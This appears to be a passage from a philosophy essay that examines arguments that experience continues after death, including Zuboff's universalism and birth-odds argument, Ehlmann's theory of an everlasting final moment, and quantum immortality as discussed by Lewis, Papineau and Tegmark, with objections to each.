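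The student's case makes it easier to believe that one subject can have separate experiences, but her two streams depend on halves of one brain and share a past. Strangers share neither a brain nor a past. Also, even if every experience feels like *mine* to whoever has it, it does not follow that every experience belongs to one *me*, just as people who each live in a home need not all live in the same one.

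According to Closer To Truth's *T. W. Clark's Content Hypothesis*, Clark considers both men's views consistent with his own, because in all three the basic condition of being conscious outlasts any individual. But Clark wrote in 1994 that no one survives, while on Zuboff's view someone does. Zuboff does not believe in a ghostly Subject either. He says the single self he proposes is no more a strange new substance than writing is a strange new book.

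### The odds against being born

Zuboff's best-known argument for universalism is about probability. On the ordinary view, he says, you would not exist if a different sperm had reached the egg from which you grew. He takes 200 million as a conservative number of competing sperm, which makes the chance of your conception 1 in 200 million. Each of your parents also had to win a lottery of this kind. For these three conceptions alone, the chance is

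1 in (200,000,000)³ = 1 in 8,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,

or 1 in 8 septillion, and the rest of your ancestors make it smaller still. If universalism is true, you were certain to exist as long as anybody was conscious.

He compares this with a hotel full of drugged sleepers. In the *hard game*, the organisers toss a coin 75 times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a pattern chosen in advance. In the *easy game*, they wake everyone. (Zuboff treats 75 tosses as equivalent to his odds of 1 in 8 septillion, but matching those odds would take about 83.) If you wake up and do not know which game they played, you should strongly suspect the easy one. Zuboff thinks that finding yourself alive is similar evidence for universalism.

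If the comparison works, it would outweigh almost any initial doubt. Suppose someone first put the odds that universalism is true at one to a trillion. Multiplying these odds by 8 septillion gives odds of 8 trillion to one in its favour.

Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* gives what its presenter, Robert Lawrence Kuhn, calls the obvious objection, which is that only people who exist can wonder why they exist, so they should not be surprised that they do. Zuboff replied that only a sleeper who has woken can reason about the hotel, and the reasoning is still good. He is right about the hotel, but Kuhn still endorses the objection, while saying he is not comfortable with it.

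Some outcome had to occur, however unlikely each one was. A shuffled pack of cards always ends up in an order that was extremely unlikely. Zuboff agrees that this is a remarkable coincidence only if someone picked out the order beforehand. He thinks you *are* picked out, because you would have been you whether you had won or lost.

The comparison seems to fail here, because a sleeper who loses the hard game still exists, whereas if another sperm had reached the egg, there would have been no one to lose. The ordinary view does not require possible people to exist before it is settled whether they will be born.

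A second difference is that the two games give different chances of a particular sleeper waking. The person in room 412, for example, was very unlikely to wake in the hard game and certain to wake in the easy one. But universalism does not make it any more likely that a particular sperm would reach a particular egg, so the birth of the human being reading this page was equally improbable on both views. Zuboff must therefore treat "I exist" as evidence of something more than this human being's existence. Yet he denies that there is any further fact about which person is me, and calls the appearance of one an illusion.

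The evidence would also support other theories. If God had decided to put your soul into whichever child your parents had, your existence would not have depended on which sperm fertilized the egg either. So the argument counts at most against the claim that you could only have come from a particular sperm and egg, and does not establish that everyone is the same subject.

Zuboff extends the argument in his book *Finding Myself* (2025). Many physicists think that conscious life could not exist if certain features of our universe had been slightly different. In an excerpt that Closer To Truth reproduces, Zuboff argues that if there are many universes, he would have found himself in whichever ones had suitable features. On the ordinary view, he could have existed only in this one, which might have been lifeless. The objections to his argument about sperm apply here too, since if this universe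 had been lifeless, there would have been nobody waiting to exist.

### What a dying person could expect

Suppose Carla has two days to live and asks what she should expect. To expect an experience normally means to expect to have it. If Clark is right that no one survives, she can expect only that there will be experiences, not that she will have them. She will not see her children grow up or remember that she had any. Clark hopes people who accept his view will be less attached to their own memories and personalities, and so find death easier to face. O'Shea did not find it comforting, because he wants his memory and identity to continue too. Lucretius would probably have agreed with O'Shea, since he thought we should not care if our atoms one day came together again.

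People who accept some version of passage disagree about what to do. Stewart thinks we have a selfish reason to look after future generations, because we will join them. The writer in The Freethinker says the next experience might be a chicken's or a beetle's, and finds this frightening because animals suffer so much on factory farms. He concludes that we should try to make life better for every being that can have experiences. Robert, by contrast, thinks that if Carla's stream might pass to a worse life, it could be rational for her to try to stay conscious indefinitely and to support research into longer lives.

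All of this advice assumes that the later experiences would matter to Carla as her own. If they are hers only in the sense that she feels no gap before them, she has no selfish reason to fear a chicken's life or hope for a happy child's. She can still care about the chicken and the child for their own sake, as people do without any theory of passage.

If Zuboff is right, Carla can expect far more, because every pleasure and pain, past, present or future, is hers, including those of the patient in the next bed. Her death doesn't change which experiences are hers. She would have as much reason to worry about a stranger's toothache next week as about her own pain tonight. Zuboff accepts this and says that self-interest should extend to all conscious organisms.

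Hilda's death at 25 could still be bad. If all experience belongs to one subject, that subject missed the good years she would have had. A baby who became conscious just after she died did not make up for that loss, because the baby would have become conscious anyway.

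## Whether never noticing one's end means that experience does not end

Clark and Stewart looked for continuing experience in other people, but according to two other arguments, it continues for the person who dies. Both start from the fact that nobody experiences the end of their own experience. Bryon Ehlmann, of Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, argues that a person's last conscious moment never ends for that person. Believers in *quantum immortality* argue that the world keeps splitting into branches and that each of us will always find ourselves in a branch where we are still alive.

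### The dream that nobody wakes from

In *The Theory of a Natural Afterlife* (2016), Ehlmann proposed that the final moment of a near-death experience becomes everlasting to the dying person. Ehlmann extended this to final moments of every kind in *The Theory of a Natural Eternal Consciousness* (2020).

Ehlmann's main comparison is with an interrupted dream. A woman dreams that she is on a beach, talking to someone she loves. Normally she discovers that it was a dream only when she wakes up. If she never wakes, she will never learn that the conversation is over, so Ehlmann thinks she will go on believing she is on the beach. He makes the same claim about a patient who counts backwards as an anaesthetic takes effect, gets to 92 and never reaches 91.

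He presents the argument as a proof with three premises:

1. People perceive time only by perceiving events in some order.
2. Consciousness comes in separate moments, about twenty a second, and each includes the expectation of another.
3. Nobody perceives the change from perceiving time to not perceiving it, as when falling asleep.

A dying person therefore has a final moment, and no later moment replaces it or lets the person learn that it was the last. Ehlmann concludes that this final moment remains the present for that person forever. He accepts that the brain stops working and that nothing physical continues. He calls the result an illusion, though one that is real to the person who has it.

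The illusion can also be unpleasant. In another version of the dream, a man with a knife is chasing the sleeper down an alley. Ehlmann thinks final moments can range from heavenly to hellish, and advises us to live so that we can be at peace in our last waking moment.

### Paused or switched off

We can grant all three premises and still reject the conclusion. Ehlmann writes that the dreamer "would still believe" she was on the beach, by which he means that "nothing would ever happen to change your awareness". But a belief can stop without another replacing it. When someone pauses a film, the last frame stays on the screen because the projector is still on. If the power fails, the screen goes dark even though no new frame has replaced the last one.

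In *The Theory of a Natural Eternal Consciousness*, an addendum to the earlier article, Ehlmann (2022) answers critics who compared the mind to a computer that has lost power. He replies that a computer, unlike a dying person, is not self-aware and so is not left believing that it is still doing its last calculation. He assumes what he needs to show. Self-awareness also seems to depend on a working brain, and an anaesthetic removes it along with the rest of experience.

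He also asks anyone who doubts him to say when and why the dying person stopped believing. The dreamer stopped because her brain failed, at the point when it could no longer support the belief. She did not notice, but a person can stop believing something without finding out that it is false.

Suppose a man with a crushed leg is in agony until an anaesthetic takes effect. If his last conscious moment stayed present to him, he would be in agony throughout a two-hour operation. Ehlmann can answer that the paused moment has no duration, so the man suffers for no extra time. But then a woman whose last moment is blissful enjoys no extra bliss either.

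A blogger who signs as Copernicus made a related criticism in *Why the Concept of a "Natural Afterlife" is Nonsense (1)* (2014), objecting that a dream needs a working brain. Ehlmann replied that the final moment exists only before death. In *Resolving the ‘Natural Afterlife’ issue* (2014), Copernicus answered that in that case there is no "after" in any objective sense. Ehlmann agreed that an outside observer could call it an ersatz afterlife, but insisted that it would seem genuine to the dying person. It may well seem genuine while she is having it, but after that it no longer seems like anything to her.

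Ehlmann thinks that waking from a dream and being startled to find it over confirms his theory. He says that brain recordings could refute it by showing that people retrieve their last conscious moments from memory before they feel surprised. But the sleeper would be just as startled if she had experienced nothing for an hour and then resumed where she had left off. And even if her consciousness had paused, it would have done so in a living brain, which a dead person lacks.

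### Ten minutes without a last moment

Suppose that a woman's final dream begins at 11:50 and includes every moment before noon, but not noon itself. If we count *t* in minutes from 11:50 and let *T* be ten minutes, she is dreaming whenever

0 ≤ *t* < *T*.

This dream has no last moment, because she is still dreaming halfway between any moment of it and noon. She could never truthfully say, during the dream, that this was its last moment. Yet the dream lasts only ten minutes. Including noon would have given it a last moment without making it any longer, because a single instant has no length.

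Real brains are not this precise, and Ehlmann's second premise implies that the dream would have a last moment. At twenty moments a second, a ten-minute dream would contain 12,000 moments, and the last would be as short as the others. But the example can test his reasoning even if no brain works this way. If an experience can last ten minutes without having a last moment, then failing to notice the last moment cannot make an experience longer. Similarly, the visual field in Wittgenstein's comparison has no visible edge, but it still does not include the whole room.

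Someone might try to fit endless experience *into* the ten minutes. One reader of the blog recalled passing out for a few seconds at the age of 11 and having a dream that seemed to last 20 or 30 minutes. He wondered whether a dying instant could seem like eternity. The arithmetic is possible. If the first minute of felt time took five minutes by the clock, and each later one took half as long as the one before, the total would be

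5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 minutes,

with no end to the felt minutes. But the brain would have to work faster and faster without limit as it died. At twenty moments a second, three seconds contain only sixty. A more likely explanation of the boy's dream is that it included the impression that a lot had already happened.

The dreamer's experience of the conversation on the beach has ended. Ehlmann could still say, correctly, that she will never learn it is over and will never be disappointed, and her family may find this comforting.

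### A world that branches

Quantum immortality depends on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics, the theory physicists use to describe atoms and particles. Suppose a radioactive atom has an even chance of decaying within an hour. Until someone checks, the theory describes the atom as in a *superposition*, a combined state that includes both decaying and not decaying. But a physicist who checks always sees only one result. According to the usual textbook account, measuring the atom makes the superposition *collapse* into a single result.

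In 1957, the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed that collapse never happens. On his view, which became the *many-worlds interpretation*, the measuring instrument and the physicist both become part of the superposition. One version of her sees that the atom has decayed, and another sees that it has not. The branches separate through *decoherence*, in which contact with the surroundings prevents them from noticeably affecting each other. Slides for a lecture by the philosopher David Wallace (LSE, 2014) describe the result as a "branching multiverse", in which each branch behaves much like the familiar world.

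"Every outcome occurs" means every outcome that the physics allows, and these outcomes do not all count equally. Each branch has a *weight*, which is the square of the size of a number called its amplitude. For example, two branches with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 have weights 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. In the textbook account, these weights are the probabilities of the two results.

### Ten rounds

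Vladimir_Nesov sums up the argument in *Quantum Immortality*, a page on the forum LessWrong. Whatever the danger, a version of you survives in some share of future worlds. Since "one can't experience nonexistence", you will always experience the life of a survivor.

Suppose a kidnapper locks a man called Omar in a room with a device that measures an atom once a minute. Each time, there is an even chance that it kills him instantly. On the many-worlds interpretation, each round halves the share of the total weight in which he is alive:

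| Rounds | Share in which Omar is alive | Share in which he is dead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 31/32 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1023/1024 |

If there is only one world, Omar's chance of surviving ten rounds is also 1/1024, so he will probably be dead at the end. But on the many-worlds interpretation, there is certain to be an Omar who survives and remembers all ten rounds. A believer in quantum immortality thinks Omar should therefore expect to survive.

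Even if the device ran forever, there would never be a round after which no living Omar was left. But we can also work out how many extra minutes he gets on average, giving each branch its weight. He survives the first minute in half of the total, the second in a quarter, and so on:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 minute.

As with the dream, there is no last moment, but the total is still small. A believer will object to this average because it includes the branches in which Omar is dead. The two sides disagree about whether to include those branches.

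### What Lewis thought we should expect

The American philosopher David Lewis discussed the argument in a 2001 lecture, a few months before he died. A journal published the lecture in 2004 as "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?" The title refers to Erwin Schrödinger's imagined cat, shut in a box with an atom whose decay would release a poison. Lewis thought that if there are no collapses, we should normally divide our expectations among future branches according to their weight. But he wrote that we should never expect to experience being dead, "because there is no such experience" (quoted in *Expecting Immortality*, 2007). According to the University of Manchester's project on his work, he therefore left out the branches in which we die and concluded that we should expect to live forever.

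Lewis did not think this was good news. Suppose a car hits a woman and the future divides into a thousand equal shares. She dies at once in 900, survives with terrible injuries in 99, and is unhurt in one. Her risk of surviving with terrible injuries is 9.9% if we count every share, but 99% if we leave out the 900 in which she dies. The same thing would happen with every later accident and illness. Lewis expected the survivors to lose their health, their mental powers and the people they loved, with no death to end it.

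The British philosopher David Papineau writes in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat* that Lewis saw this prospect as a reason to wish the interpretation were false, but not as a reason to believe it is false.

### Whether the empty branches count

Papineau was mainly replying to the philosopher Peter Lewis, who argued in 2000 that a believer in branching should agree to join the cat in its box if refusing might bring a punishment. Papineau thinks whether they should agree depends on which outcomes we count. We can apply both rules to Hilda at 25, when the rest of her life would be worth 180 units. Suppose the box kills her in branches that carry half of the total weight, and the punishment for staying out would reduce the value of her life by 10 units in every branch.

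If she counts only the branches where she survives, getting in is worth 180 and staying out is worth 170, so she should get in. If she counts every branch, getting in is worth

(½ × 180) + (½ × 0) = 90,

and she should stay out. (The zero means only that those branches contain no more good life for her.)

Papineau sees no good reason to adopt the rule under which she should get in. He argues that a branch in which she has no experiences is worse than one in which she has a good life, which is the deprivation account applied to branches. He offers this as a reply to the objection that the first branch does not matter because only experiences have value. He adds that if outcomes without experience did not matter, people who believe in a single world could also ignore the risk of death.

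Papineau rejects the argument that survival is certain because every survivor will be certain of having survived. He replies that survivors have this certainty only afterwards, and that before Hilda gets in, the branches in which she lives have a total weight of one half. He accepts that the argument would work if a branch could not exist without a conscious mind, since there would then be no empty branches. But on the usual version of the interpretation, decoherence separates the branches whether or not anyone is there.

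Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, also answers Lewis's doubt that believers in branching can make sense of probability. He argues that their account of probability is coherent and better than the orthodox one.

Quantum immortality therefore contains the same mistake as Ehlmann's theory, but at a different point in the argument. If the physics is right, Omar does have further experiences in 1/1024 of the total, while Ehlmann's dreamer has none. But those experiences exist because of the branching, not because nobody can experience being dead. The argument uses the impossibility of experiencing death only as a reason to ignore the other 1023/1024. Omar is still absent from those branches, and the impossibility of experiencing death shows only that he does not notice his absence.

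Counting only survivors also leads to bad choices in less exotic cases. One treatment might instantly kill the patient in half of the total weight of branches and cure her perfectly in the rest, while another always cures her but causes a mild headache in one branch in a thousand. The first treatment is better by this rule because every survivor feels fine, even though her children would lose her in half of the total weight.

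### What a defender can still say

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the argument by separating two questions. The first, "What should I expect to happen?", is about all the branches, and the answer depends on their weights. The second, "In which futures should I expect to find myself?", is about only the branches in which the person asking survives. A woman who asks what home she could give a child, if she had one, can ignore the futures in which she is childless, and Omar can likewise ignore the futures that do not contain him.

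Questions like the second also have answers in a single world. If a surgical patient asks where she will wake up if she survives, the answer is the recovery room, but she learns nothing from it about whether she will survive. The defender replies that on the many-worlds interpretation the condition is certain to be met for Omar, because somebody with his memories and character will walk out of the room. If Parfit was right that links of memory and character are what matter, instant death in the other branches may be no worse than failing to divide into more people.

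That is a serious reply, and someone who wants only to continue *somewhere* has not miscalculated. But they will have trouble explaining their other choices. Offered a quantum lottery, most people would rather win in 99% of the total weight than in 1%, although some version of them wins either way. It would be strange to care how much of the future contains a prize but not how much of it contains anyone to enjoy it. The physicist Sean Carroll, whom *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* also discusses, argues that one version's winnings do not make up for another's losses.

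Believers and critics also disagree about whether Omar has learned that the many-worlds interpretation is true if he walks out after ten rounds. David Lewis thought that repeated survival would be excellent evidence for it. Papineau replied that Omar has learned that *he* survived, which was no more likely with many worlds than with one. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* answers that this requires a hidden fact about which survivor is really Omar, and many believers in branching deny that there are such facts. Either way, Omar could not convince a friend who had watched through the window, because the probability that she would see him survive was 1/1024 with many worlds or with one.

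### Slow deaths

Omar's device kills him before he can notice anything, and few real deaths are like that. *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004) quotes three conditions for the thought experiment set by the physicist Max Tegmark, who takes it seriously. The random event must be quantum, it must kill the person or knock them out before they can become aware of the result, and it must be virtually certain to kill, not just injure. Tegmark noted that most accidents and common causes of death do not meet all three.

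Suppose a woman is dying of pneumonia over three days, and each day she gets worse in 95% of the weight still on the path towards death. By the third evening, she is confused and barely awake in 0.95³, or about 86%, of the total weight. She still has experiences in those branches, so even someone who counts only survivors has to count them. She should expect to become very ill, and nothing steers her towards a branch where she gets better. *Expecting Immortality* makes a similar point about a person who sees a bullet coming. Part of what that person should expect is to see the bullet, "and then no more".

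The rule becomes stranger as she loses her last traces of awareness. Those branches count in full while she can still dimly feel the warmth of the blanket, but not at all once she feels nothing and never will again. The loss of a faint sensation would therefore change what she should expect from near-certain stupor to certain survival. If awareness fades by degrees, there may be no definite moment when this change occurs.

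The physicist Chad Orzel, in *You Will Never Die* (2011), was not persuaded that gradual dying solves the problem. He pointed out that a Tegmark in an immortal branch would say the same things about fading away. A defender can add that the woman recovers in some tiny share of the total, however ill she has been. If the interpretation is true, she does, but the same was true of Omar, and she has no more reason than he had to ignore the rest. Even if she ignores the rest, she still has to expect the illness first and then the long decline that Lewis described.
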